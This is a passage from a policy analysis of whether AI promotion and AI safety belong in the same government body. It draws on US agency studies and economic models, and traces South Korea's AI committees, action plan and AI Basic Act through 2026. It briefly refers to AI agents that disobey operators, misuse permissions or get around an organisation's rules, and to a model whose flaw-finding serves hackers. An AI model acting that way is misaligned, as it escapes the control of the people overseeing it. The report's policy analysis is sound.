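All these cases came to public attention because something went wrong or because critics feared it would. Joint bodies that work well attract no inquiries, so these cases may make dual mandates look worse than they are. Carrigan therefore compared 144 US federal agencies, using the White House budget office's scores for more than 1,000 government programmes between 2002 and 2008. The scores ran from 0 to 100, and Carrigan used the part that rated how far each programme had achieved its goals.

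The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 on average, against 56.9 for the rest. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for differences in funding and political leaning, and the same size among agencies within the same department. Most other combinations of work, such as research with grants, did not clearly lower scores. So regulation does seem difficult to combine with other work.

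On average, though, the mixed agencies performed about equally badly at both jobs. Their regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, a difference too small to mean anything. These scores do not support the more specific prediction behind the argument for separation, that regulation suffers while the other job does well.

That pattern suggests confusion more than neglect. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. Carrigan found that this difference accounted for some of the gap in performance, but most of the gap remained unexplained. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), adds that agencies with many programmes struggle largely because they have to take conflicting stances towards the same people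 or firms. An AI ministry would be in that position if it sought investment from a company while also threatening to fine it.

The study cannot settle the matter for AI. A regulator with modest goals could score well and still miss a disaster. Only 11 of the 144 agencies did nothing but regulate, so most of the comparison is with agencies that do not regulate at all. A gap between agencies at one time also does not show what would happen if a government split one of them, because governments may give mixed mandates to the agencies with the hardest problems. The figures do weaken the case for blaming any failure at a joint body on its other job. An agency that is bad at everything may need clearer instructions or better managers as much as it needs a smaller mandate.

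### The case for keeping the roles together

Carrigan distinguishes between an agency's goals and the tasks that serve them. Two goals can conflict even though the tasks overlap, and splitting them between agencies then has a drawback. The US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates and also supervises banks, is the clearest example. At a congressional hearing in March 2010, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that the Fed's expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Supporters added that supervision supplied data for setting interest rates and helped the Fed decide when to lend to banks in trouble. Opponents replied that several large banks had failed under the Fed's supervision, and that it might set interest rates to protect struggling banks and hide its own mistakes.

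The overlap in AI is at least as large. Testing how well a model writes software can help a government judge both the model's commercial value and its usefulness to hackers. Few people can design such tests, and two public bodies would compete to hire them with each other as well as with the AI companies. This is a good reason to share test results and perhaps staff, but a weaker reason to share a director, because a safety body can use the same laboratory as a promotion office without taking orders from that office.

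Joint bodies also have better access to decisions. Officials who work beside the people drafting an AI investment plan hear about it while they can still change it, whereas an outside body may first see it when it is published. In the numerical example, this access determines whether advice takes effect. A government can give outsiders some of the same access by law, for instance by requiring ministries to consult them before a decision and to answer them in writing. But a legal right to comment on a finished draft gives them less influence than being present while officials write it.

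Another argument is that safety is a condition of adoption, as British and South Korean ministers have said. If people will not use AI that they distrust, a body that wants them to use it has its own reason to make it safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that this works only if the benefit of safety soon appears in the figures that officials' superiors watch. Officials respond to their own rewards and workload, so a benefit to society is not enough.

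A ministry that promotes AI also has good reason to prevent some of its harms. A scandal over a biased benefits system, for example, could put other public agencies off AI within months. A small chance of a catastrophe in ten years' time, however, doesn't affect this year's adoption figures. The argument for combining the two roles is therefore fairly persuasive for everyday reliability and fairness, but the ministry's incentive to promote AI offers little protection against rare and severe harm, which most safety institutes were set up to study.

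A safety body with no other duties can also be too cautious. If its superiors blame it for every accident and give it no credit for useful products, it has a reason to delay or refuse whatever it can. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem in which contractors who own their equipment may protect it when they should be using it. A joint body has to consider both the harm from accidents and the loss of useful products. It may weigh them badly, but someone in government has to weigh them, and splitting the agencies only moves that task to a higher level.

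Congress chose a compromise for the Federal Reserve in 2010. It left bank supervision there and created a vice chairman post meant to give that work more weight. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau that was formally part of the Federal Reserve but had a single purpose and a head appointed by the president. That bureau resembles the ring-fenced unit in the numerical example, except that it could do more than advise.

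### Two advocates and one decision

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason, unrelated to neglect or capture, to assign promotion and safety to separate bodies instead of having one body weigh them against each other. A decision-maker needs evidence on both sides of a question, and it is hard to motivate one person to look for both. Tirole set out a simple version of this argument in 1993.

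Suppose a government is deciding whether to relax a rule on AI, tighten it or leave it alone. It will relax or tighten the rule if it has good evidence for that change and none for the other. If it has good evidence for both changes or for neither, it will leave the rule alone. An investigator who looks for evidence on one side has a 60% chance of finding it. The government cannot easily judge the quality of an investigation, so it rewards the investigator according to the decision, with 100 if the rule changes and nothing if it stays the same.

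An investigator who searches one side can expect a reward of 0.6 × 100 = 60. Searching both sides takes twice the work but lowers the expected reward to 48, because the rule changes only if exactly one search succeeds, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The investigator will therefore search only one side. Tirole shows that this happens whenever a search is more likely than not to succeed, whatever amounts the government attaches to each decision.

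The government can solve the problem by hiring two investigators and rewarding one only if the government relaxes the rule and the other only if it tightens the rule. Each investigator will be rewarded just 24% of the time, so the rewards must be large enough to make searching worthwhile, but the government gets both searches done. Courts work this way, with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and Tirole sees the same logic in governments, where a labour ministry represents workers and an industry ministry represents industry.

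The result depends on conditions that matter for AI. If the government could recognise good evidence and pay for it directly, one investigator would do as well as two. A technical institute whose experts judge one another's work may come close to making this possible. The example also assumes that investigators disclose what they find, but real advocates have reason to hide whatever hurts their case. Tirole notes that nobody expects a defence lawyer to reveal evidence against the defendant. The result also requires someone to hear both sides and decide sensibly, which Tirole admits is a strong assumption.

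Where the conditions hold, they favour separate promotion and safety offices that bring their evidence to the same decision-maker, such as a council chaired by the prime minister. If a single ministry does both jobs and settles the conflict internally, the council receives one recommendation and may never learn that anyone disagreed. Evidence from a remote safety institute may not reach the council either, if the council has no duty to hear it. The two offices also need comparable resources. If the safety office has too few staff to find problems, ministers may easily be reassured by its silence, even though that silence is very weak evidence of safety.

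Governments can also use different monitors before and after an accident. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) model the regulation of risky industries and find that this separation makes an investigation more likely, helps to prevent regulatory capture and improves welfare. One reason this might hold in practice is that an inspector who approved a system has little wish to discover that it was unsafe.

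Tirole describes a similar handover in state-owned companies. A ministry that favours the industry oversees a project while costs stay within reason, and the finance ministry takes control if they run over. This gives the company's managers a reason to keep costs down, because they know an overrun would bring a stricter overseer. An AI law could likewise leave oversight of a model with the ministry that promotes the industry until a test result crosses a fixed threshold, then transfer it to a safety regulator. The law would have to give the promoting ministry no say in who runs the test.

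## South Korea's Safety and Trust Subcommittee and what replaced it

South Korea has organised safety work in two ways within councils set up to promote AI. The National AI Committee started in September 2024 with a Safety and Trust subcommittee. The National AI Strategy Committee, which replaced it a year later, has no subcommittee of that name and has divided the work among its own units, several ministries and the intelligence service. Both councils had the president as chair and aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI countries. They are therefore easier to compare than bodies in different countries, although the government, the law and AI itself all changed in between.

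### The 2024 committee

The National AI Committee grew out of a high-level council the science ministry launched in April 2024. In July the cabinet approved a decree that raised the council to presidential level and allowed it up to 45 members, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*. The committee covered major AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure such as data centres, regulation, the spread of ethical principles, and the effects of AI on education, work and the economy. Only the ethical principles clearly concern safety or trust, as the item on regulation could have meant tightening or loosening rules.

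When it launched on 26 September 2024, the committee had 30 private members, 10 members of ministerial rank, the president's science secretary and a deputy director of the National Security Office. The ministerial members included the heads of the privacy and communications regulators, who routinely deal with trust problems. The ministers of defence, health and labour were not members.

President Yoon appointed the heads of five subcommittees that day, according to the Office of the President. Oh Hye-yeon, a computer scientist at the science and technology university KAIST, led Safety and Trust. Cho Sung-bae of Yonsei University led Technology and Innovation, and Go Jin, who had chaired an earlier presidential committee on digital government, led Industry and Public. Kim Sun of Seoul National University led Talent and Infrastructure, and the lawyer Kang Min-goo led Law and Regulation.

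At the first meeting, the head of the chipmaker SK Hynix gave the presentation on private investment. None of the presentations was about safety, but safety and security came up in the discussion afterwards, along with copyright and privacy.

### What the subcommittee did

Very little is known about the subcommittee's work. The government seems never to have published its remit, membership, minutes or findings. The best indication of what it worked on is the presidential official's prediction that it would focus on deepfakes and fake news.

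Oh spoke publicly about AI while chairing the subcommittee. At an event in November 2024, Samsung, Naver and four other Korean companies described how they were keeping the safety pledges they had made in Seoul that May. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety* reported that Oh talked at the event about international competition over AI and the technology's value as a strategic asset. Oh spoke as director of KAIST's AI research institute, so the talk is poor evidence of what the subcommittee was doing.

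Politics explains part of the silence. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, less than ten weeks after the launch, and parliament impeached him soon afterwards. The council still held its third meeting on 20 February 2025 under the acting president, Choi, who wanted the country to lead the world in using AI, according to Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held*. The first item for decision was the science minister's plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025). It proposed more computing power, a world-class Korean model, more AI specialists and a set of flagship projects, and justified them partly by the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

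So the crisis disrupted AI promotion less than safety work, as critics of dual mandates would expect. This is weak evidence for their view, though, because a ministry with a finished investment plan would have been ahead of any new group of part-time outside experts, whatever the group's subject.

While the council had a subcommittee for safety, the government used a different group for the safety work it considered a matter of national security. In March 2025 the Office of National Security brought together officials from seven agencies to review how they were handling threats from AI, according to the presidential office's announcement, *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025).

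### Eight subcommittees, none of them for safety

Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency in June 2025, had promised during the campaign to strengthen the council. According to Digital Policy Alert, the decree that replaced the old committee in September 2025 ended its members' terms and moved its affairs, support team and budget to the new one. The Safety and Trust subcommittee ended with the old committee, so its closure required no separate announcement or explanation.

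The National AI Strategy Committee could have up to 50 members, including the ministers of defence, health, labour, the environment and small business. It had three vice chairs, and the one from outside government worked full time. It also became responsible for coordinating AI projects between ministries and checking how well ministries carried out their plans. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, expected these changes to turn a mainly advisory council into one that made strategy and oversaw its implementation. A separate council of AI officers, with a vice minister from each ministry, was to follow up on the details.

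The new committee formed eight subcommittees of about ten people each, as Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities* reported that month. They were:

- Technology Innovation and Infrastructure
- Industry AX and Ecosystem ("AX" is the government's abbreviation for AI transformation)
- Public AX
- Data
- Society
- Global Cooperation
- Science and Talent
- Defence and Security

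These names are inferred from a later list and the changes made before it. Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026) lists the ten subcommittees that existed a year later, and the committee had announced which ones it added and split in the meantime. None of the new committee's first eight subcommittees had "safety" or "trust" in its name. Law and Regulation was also gone, so the new committee had dropped both of the old subcommittees that dealt mainly with rules or risks.

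"Security" in the Defence and Security subcommittee's name translates *anbo*, which means national security, rather than *boan*, the word for protecting computers and information. The subcommittee is therefore less of a replacement for Safety and Trust than its English name suggests. Its work in the first year was a catalogue of military data and a larger AI organisation at the defence ministry, both of which concern the use of AI in the armed forces.

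### Where the work went

The committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has twelve strategic areas, ranging from computing infrastructure and talent to culture, defence and welfare. None is named after safety or trust. The plan assigns a lead body and a deadline to each of its 326 recommendations. The science ministry leads 121 of them, the National Intelligence Service (NIS) ten and the committee itself nine. Three groups of security tasks come under the "AI highway", the area for data centres and data.

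The four cases that separated safety, security and trust earlier have ended up in very different places.

The faked video of a politician was closest to what officials had expected the 2024 subcommittee to deal with. The action plan gave the NIS until mid-2026 to draw up plans for better technology to detect deepfakes and other false information. An intelligence service is an awkward judge of which political videos are false, and the plan limits its role. The service may work on private-sector matters only when a ministry asks for help, and it must report to parliament on its AI activities and budget. In their joint ethics principles of August 2026, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), the ministries also named false and manipulated information as a threat to democratic decisions. The first committee's job had been to spread such principles.

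The model that finds flaws in software has received the most attention. Only some Korean hacking victims report what happened, according to the action plan, because they fear damage to their image and fines of up to 100 billion won. The committee therefore took on a roadmap for a system that the United States and the European Union already use. Outside researchers may look for flaws in a company's or agency's systems and report them. The owner then repairs the flaw, and the details become public. The plan sets these steps:

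1. The committee finishes the roadmap by March 2026.
2. The science ministry and the NIS run a pilot with willing companies and agencies by the end of 2026, and choose an organisation to manage the system.
3. The two bodies change the law during 2027.

The plan also addresses AI models that disobey their operators, but spreads the subject across several recommendations. The science ministry and the privacy regulator have until the end of 2026 to work out protections for robots and for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The dangers listed include malfunctions, misuse of permissions and ways around an organisation's rules. Another recommendation is for the science ministry to set up a system that continuously checks Korea's own AI models. The NIS is to build a test site for government AI by mid-2027, where companies and friendly hackers will try to make systems fail. It is also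 to prepare with other agencies for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI. The Korean AI Safety Institute, which is provided for in Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, does its research outside the committee.

The biased hiring tool is the hardest case to assign. The Society subcommittee is the obvious choice, but its main reported achievement in its first year was a plan for stable employment as industries change. Fairness is one of the seven ethics principles, but nobody enforces them.

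The word "safety" still appears elsewhere in the strategy, but with a different meaning. *Korea's National AI Strategy* (Kim, 2025) lists "Safety & Security" as one of eight areas of daily life, alongside health care and education, in which the state wants to offer AI services. This category covers using AI to protect people from crime or accidents, without making anyone responsible for checking the AI.

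### The March 2026 reorganisation and Mythos

The committee changed its structure six months after it began. It amended its operating rules at its second plenary on 25 February 2026 and announced the changes a month later, DigitalToday reported. It went from eight subcommittees and six task forces to ten subcommittees, two special committees and one task force. It also appointed another 45 people, for a total of 127.

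Two of the changes affected safety and trust. The committee raised its task forces on security and on the regions to special committees. This time "security" meant *boan*, the protection of systems. The committee also added a subcommittee on AI Democracy. The other changes split Science and Talent in two and set up a task force on law.

AI Democracy has so far worked mostly on how AI could improve democracy. It helped with a strategy for what the committee calls the world's best AI democratic government, and it plans a prototype of an online "AI Public Forum". Its next product, a set of norms for democracy in the age of AI, could come closer to the subject of fake news, which was meant to be one of the Safety and Trust subcommittee's main subjects.

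In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found software flaws people had missed for 27 years. The National AI Strategy Committee tracked the consequences through its new security special committee and pressed ahead with the system for reporting flaws. It deserves credit for foresight, because the roadmap for that system was in the action plan before anyone outside Anthropic had seen what the model could do. But on the public record, its response to Mythos itself was mainly monitoring.

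Mythos also came shortly before the committee lost its full-time vice chair. The president had no AI secretary either, because Ha Jung-woo had left that post in April to run for parliament. Both posts were still empty in early August, when *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (박, 2026) reported that companies and academics were increasingly worried about the vacancies. DigitalToday reported that the steering committee kept meeting every two weeks under the science minister, and Ha later said that this had kept the work going. For several months, the minister in charge of promoting AI was therefore also running the committee that was tracking the risk from Mythos.

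Ha returned as vice chair on 31 August and said that Mythos had made AI more important to national security. A week later, on its first anniversary, the committee promised to build security into every stage of an AI model's life, from development to daily operation. According to *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다* (박, 2026), the special committee will write a national framework for AI cybersecurity that also works with other countries' systems.

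### The October seminar on slowing AI down

On 1 October 2026 the committee held a seminar on whether to slow the development of AI, an idea that large American technology companies had raised. 박 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* that the committee rejected a slowdown and wanted South Korea to keep building its own frontier models while strengthening verification and control even faster. Ha accepted that the risks had grown, but thought the important thing was to find a way for the country to become one of the leaders, which Ha said required safe frontier AI.

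There are good arguments for this position. South Korea trails the United States and China, so a pause there would do little to delay the most dangerous models, which would be built elsewhere. To test advanced models, officials also need people who understand them, and many of those people learn by building them. A country that stopped building them would have less to offer in international talks about safety.

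The reasoning still depended on the committee's promotional goal. The committee assumed that Korea had to catch up with two rivals and stay ahead of several others, so it did not have to ask whether a place in the top three was worth the added risk. The second half of the formula is also much harder to check than the first. Anyone can see whether a Korean company has released a new model, but it is hard to tell whether verification is faster unless someone has measured how fast it was before.

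An independent safety body might well have reached the same conclusion, but it would have come to the seminar as an advocate in Dewatripont and Tirole's sense, with the job of finding the best case for caution. In October, none of the committee's ten subcommittees was responsible for making the case for slowing down.

### The third plenary

The full committee met on 6 November 2026, more than eight months after its previous plenary. The president chairs the committee, but Ha ran this meeting. The members approved a framework for AI legislation, seven new task forces and a plan for sharing data between public bodies.

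The framework was a reaction to a sharp rise in AI bills. Between the opening of the current parliament in 2024 and 19 October 2026, about 29 months, members and the government introduced 477 bills that mention AI. The previous parliament had 170 in four years, so the monthly rate rose about 4.7 times. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) adds that the committee worried about whether the bills would fit together.

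The framework sorts AI laws into four fields: developing AI, spreading it through industry and government, ensuring safety and trust, and preventing misuse. After fourteen months, the council was using the term "safety and trust" again, this time for a category of law. Two of the four fields concern harm, a larger share than safety ever had among the subcommittees.

The principles that go with the fields are more cautious about new rules. 김 (2026) describes them in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. The main exception is defence and national security, which the act does not cover. For companies, the aim is to clarify existing standards rather than add duties. The government will legislate quickly if AI misuse becomes a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws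 cannot deal with it.

This last principle works better for deepfakes than for models that don't follow instructions. Deepfakes cause harm in many separate cases, so parliament can observe the first ones and then change the law, but when a failure is rare and severe, the first case may be a disaster. The committee will help ministries apply the framework and check whether they do, but members of parliament can still introduce any bills they like.

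The seven task forces are meant to take on problems that cross ministries or that existing units cannot handle alone. Three report directly to Ha:

- opportunities for young people
- the national response to superintelligence
- strategic international cooperation on AI

The other four deal with:

- national cyber resilience
- AI in culture and content
- a "data flywheel", meaning a growing supply of training data
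- a Korean "full stack" of AI models, chips and services

The task force on superintelligence has until June 2027 to find ten tasks that would strengthen the action plan for an age of superintelligence. This is its whole published remit, which does not mention testing models or setting limits. The remit also does not specify whether the tasks should protect the country from superintelligence or help the country build it. The action plan leans towards building it, as it already calls for the science ministry to open a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026 to develop the most advanced AI, including systems with human-level general ability.

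By March 2027, the cyber resilience task force should produce a method for diagnosing the security of AI systems and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery at AI data centres. The task force on training data has a target of one trillion tokens, the small pieces of text and other material from which models learn. The committee still had to settle each group's staff and schedule with the ministries, and expected the task forces to start work at the end of November.

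### The seven questions

| Question | Safety and Trust subcommittee, 2024–25 | Units with safety or security work, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to abolish? | Easy: it depended on a council set up by decree | The law protects the committee, but the committee can change its own units |
| Whom does it report to? | A full committee under the president | The full committee; for superintelligence, the vice chair |
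| Can it see inside companies? | No known power | No known power; companies volunteer for the flaw-reporting pilot |
| Must anyone respond? | No known duty | Ministries must, if the full committee recommends a legal change |
| Does it publish? | No known report | The committee publishes plans; no known duty on its units |
| What money and staff does it have? | No known budget of its own | 127 part-time and full-time members in all; task force staff undecided |
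| Who chooses the head? | The president | The president's former AI secretary leads the committee |

The biggest improvement is the duty to respond to recommendations under Article 8 of the AI Basic Act, since the 2024 subcommittee had nothing like it. But the duty applies only to recommendations from the full committee, so a warning from the security special committee or a task force triggers it only if the members above it agree to pass the warning on. Most of those members are there to promote AI.

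The new legal basis protects the committee more than its individual subcommittees. The text of the act from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has articles on the committee's functions and its expert committees, but the subcommittees' names and subjects come from operating rules that the committee amended in a single meeting in February 2026. The committee could drop the security special committee in the same way. The superintelligence task force could lapse without an amendment, because its only published assignment ends in June 2027.

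Neither council gave its safety units a way to obtain information from AI companies. The science ministry has inspection powers under the AI Basic Act, so the committee could ask it for help. The committee therefore depends on the ministry for information about companies, even though it is supposed to check the ministry's work.

### Did spreading the work strengthen it?

The 2024 subcommittee, whose membership was not published, issued no known advice, so it was easy to improve on. Its successors have produced a roadmap and a list of tasks with dates, and have named officials to carry them out. Cybersecurity has grown from a minor subject into one with a special committee, a task force and a large part of the action plan. Finding flaws in software and studying bias in hiring require very different expertise, and a single subcommittee of about ten people would have struggled to cover both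 well.

Spreading the work also puts it closer to decisions. The people who planned the flaw-reporting system worked inside the body that wrote the action plan, so the system went into the plan with a deadline. In the previous section's numerical example, a separate safety unit was worth having only if most of its advice took effect. By that measure, a few security experts inside the committee may do more good than a larger group whose reports go unread.

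These gains went mostly to security, however, which already had powerful supporters in the NIS and the defence ministry, and frequent hacking scandals kept ministers interested in it. Trust did much worse. It has a set of voluntary principles, a field in a legislative framework and a subcommittee that focuses more on improving democracy than on protecting people from unfair decisions. Safety in the strict sense, meaning the behaviour of the AI systems themselves, did better than trust but worse than security. Its tasks are split among the science ministry, the privacy regulator, the NIS, the safety institute and the superintelligence task force.

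Several agencies can share a subject successfully if someone tracks all the work, as the committee does for the AI budget, but nobody does this for safety. If the science ministry missed its deadline for protections against disobedient AI agents, the delay would be one of 326 items in a progress review. A Safety and Trust chair on the full committee would at least have had a reason to raise it.

The reorganisation strengthened security but diluted the rest of the safety and trust work. The old subcommittee might have done no better had it survived, since it had a chair but no powers or staff. The country mainly lost a person whose job was to object. The committee could restore that role without a new subcommittee by making one of its vice chairs answer to the plenary for every safety task in the plan.

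## South Korea's AI Basic Act: one ministry promotes and enforces

The AI Basic Act gives the Ministry of Science and ICT the power to inspect AI companies and also makes it responsible for building up the industry. The National AI Strategy Committee has no power to inspect them.

### One law, two purposes

Members of parliament first proposed a general AI law in July 2020. The version that passed on 26 December 2024 merged 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Government and opposition parties both supported it, about three weeks after President Yoon declared martial law. Before the vote, the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy complained that the text had received "only one or two non-transparent reviews", Asia Business Daily reported.

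The act's aims, set out in Article 1, are to protect "human rights and dignity", improve the quality of life and strengthen "national competitiveness". The quotations are from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Article 1 does not rank these aims, so the ministry cannot use it to resolve conflicts between them.

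Under Article 6, in the next chapter, the ministry writes a master plan every three years. According to the Korean text that ITIF quotes, the plan is meant to promote AI technology and industry and make the country more competitive. Articles 7 and 8 put the national committee under the president and list its functions. Article 9 deals with members' conflicts of interest, and Article 10 allows subcommittees, special committees and expert groups. The version of Article 7 that parliament passed in 2024 also limited how long the committee would exist.

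Articles 13 to 26 support the AI industry. The state can pay for research, help firms adopt AI, train specialists, recruit foreign ones and help companies sell abroad. It can also designate clusters of AI firms, open test sites and promote data centres. The ministry must run a platform for training data, and small firms get priority in support programmes. Some of the research money is for safety functions and privacy.

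Politicians have described 80 to 90% of the act as promotion. The Ministry of Science and ICT's official list of headings has 46 articles, including 17 in the chapter on industry and ten in the chapter on ethics and trust. Only six of the 46 set duties for companies, and the politicians' figure is about right only if the other 40 all count as promotion.

At the end of 2025, parliament passed amendments that added three articles to the industry chapter, on research institutes and help with the cost of using AI, but none to the chapter on trust. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily. In October, a further amendment required government projects to share the training data they produce, Newspim reported.

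### What companies have to do

The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products built on it. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains the final decree that sets out the details.

Article 31, on transparency, requires a company to tell people in advance that a product uses generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) or high-impact AI (which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights). The company must also label generative AI output. A hidden mark that only software can read is enough for ordinary output, but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. The company can skip these steps if the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

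Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI. The act lists ten areas where it can occur, and the government can add others by decree:

- energy
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- decisions about individuals, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- public services
- the assessment of schoolchildren

Companies decide for themselves whether their product qualifies and may ask the ministry to confirm. If it qualifies, they need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results, protection for users and a person who supervises the system. They must publish the main points and keep the records for five years. They should also try to assess the product's effect on basic rights, but this is not compulsory. Government bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, which gives suppliers a commercial reason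 to do the assessment.

Article 32 covers the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion calculations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. The model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect basic rights widely and significantly. Its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for managing them, and report the results to the ministry.

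The act covers the four earlier cases unevenly. A faked video of a politician needs a visible label, although someone who makes one to deceive voters is unlikely to add it. A biased hiring tool is high-impact AI, so its supplier has duties. But the act exempts "users", who merely receive an AI product, and an employer that buys the tool for its own recruitment appears to count as a user. The model that finds software flaws and the model that disobeys its operators are covered mainly if they are large enough for Article 32. Even then, a developer could argue that a model's hacking ability threatens computers more than basic rights.

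### From a suspicion to a fine

When the ministry suspects that a company has broken the rules, it can take these steps:

1. It demands documents from the company, investigates and, if necessary, inspects the premises. The draft decree of September 2025 let it skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence or judged a complaint frivolous.
2. If it confirms a breach, it orders the company to correct it.
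3. If the company disobeys the order, it imposes a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000.

Two breaches can lead directly to a fine, as the table shows.

| Duty | First sanction | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | Fine | At once |
| Label AI output | Corrective order | If the company disobeys |
| Take safety measures for high-impact AI | Corrective order | If the company disobeys |
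| Appoint a Korean representative (large foreign firms) | Fine | At once |
| Assess effects on basic rights | None | Never |

Shin & Kim list no specific sanction for the duties on the largest models. The ministry's general power to order corrections probably covers those duties. If so, a developer would risk a fine only by defying an order.

The fines are tiny for the companies most likely to train such models. The maximum is about 16 minutes' revenue for a firm that makes 1 trillion won a year, which is one of the thresholds at which a foreign firm must appoint a Korean representative. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. The AI Basic Act's only prison sentence, of up to three years, is for people who leak company secrets they learned while carrying out duties under the act.

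The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026 for investigations, corrective orders and fines. During that period it will investigate only in exceptional cases, which Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation.

The exception makes sense for a hospital system that kills a patient, because an investigation might prevent further deaths. But the exception does little to prevent rare, catastrophic failures. Pausing investigations also goes further than the companies' main complaint required. The ministry could have waived fines for a year while still inspecting companies to learn how they manage risk.

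### Who can review the ministry's choices

A company that disagrees with the ministry about whether its product is high-impact can ask for a second decision, but that request also goes to the ministry. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to make the first decision, or longer in complex cases. South Korean courts can review the ministry's corrective orders and fines, as they can for other ministries, but a court case is slow and begins only after the ministry has acted.

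Nobody has a similar way to challenge the ministry when it does nothing. Someone who thinks a hiring tool discriminated against them can complain, but the act creates no independent body to reconsider a decision not to investigate. The companies the ministry regulates are therefore best placed to challenge it, and they will usually want less enforcement.

The national committee has no role in individual cases. Members of parliament can ask questions and demand figures, and the national human rights commission can criticise. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports the commission's warning that the decree's vagueness will probably create loopholes. None of these bodies can order the ministry to open an investigation.

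The ministry's dual role matters most when it has a stake in the result. It could help pay for a Korean company's flagship model and then receive that company's report on the model's risks under Article 32. Reading the report leniently would protect the ministry's own project, and no outsider would have to see the report before the model's release. Judging by its headings, the act does not require the ministry to separate its promotion and enforcement staff.

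### The Korean AI Safety Institute

The ministry has a technical institute that could give it a more independent opinion. In May 2024, then science minister Lee Jong-ho announced that an AI safety institute would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. He praised innovation by big technology companies but said "we cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks" (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). The institute opened that November, a month before parliament passed the act. Article 12 of the act then gave it a legal basis under the ministry.

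The act makes the institute responsible for analysing risks, developing standards and methods for safety tests, and working with other countries. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* also lists work on national security risks, studies of AI's impact, an information system and a consulting service. The institute advises the regulator and companies, including on how to make a model safer, but the document lists no power to order changes, block a release or impose a fine.

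The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* page lists three missions: improving the scientific understanding of safety, advancing safety policy, and "supporting Korean AI companies in the area of AI safety". Supporting companies gives the institute a mild version of the ministry's double role, though helping a company with safety conflicts less with testing than helping it find investors would. Companies may also speak more openly to an adviser that cannot punish them, but they have less reason to if they expect it to pass what it learns to the ministry above it.

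The institute worked with the Safety and Trust subcommittee of the first National AI Committee to develop and coordinate policy. This gave its researchers a direct link to the president's council until the subcommittee closed.

ITIF wants the act to impose fewer duties, but it would expand the institute's role to include testing AI systems after companies put them into use in sensitive fields, recording failures and publishing the results. These tests would replace the computing threshold, which ITIF considers a poor guide to risk because small adjustments after training can make a model much more powerful. The proposal is useful for hospitals and banks, where failures show up in use, but testing after release is too late for a model that could help a novice make a weapon.

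The science ministry's spending plans leave little room for a bigger institute. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports figures for 2027 that a member of the ruling party obtained. Out of a budget of 9.43 trillion won, the ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion, under a third of one percent of the budget, on AI safety and trust. The ratio between the two is 224 to 1.

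The ratio exaggerates the neglect, since chips and data centres cost far more than researchers, and other bodies, such as the intelligence service, also work on AI security. But the amount is still small, because it has to cover all safety and trust work in a ministry that is both supervising companies and preparing to evaluate the country's own frontier models.

### The first year

With enforcement on hold, the ministry has spent much of the first year explaining the rules. By September 2026, its help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, according to the newspaper Electronic Times. The ministry had already published detailed guidelines, but companies still did not know when to label AI output or whether their products were high-impact. Seoul Shinmun reported that the ministry began revising its guidelines on high-impact AI in September and aimed to finish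 by January 2027, or by June at the latest.

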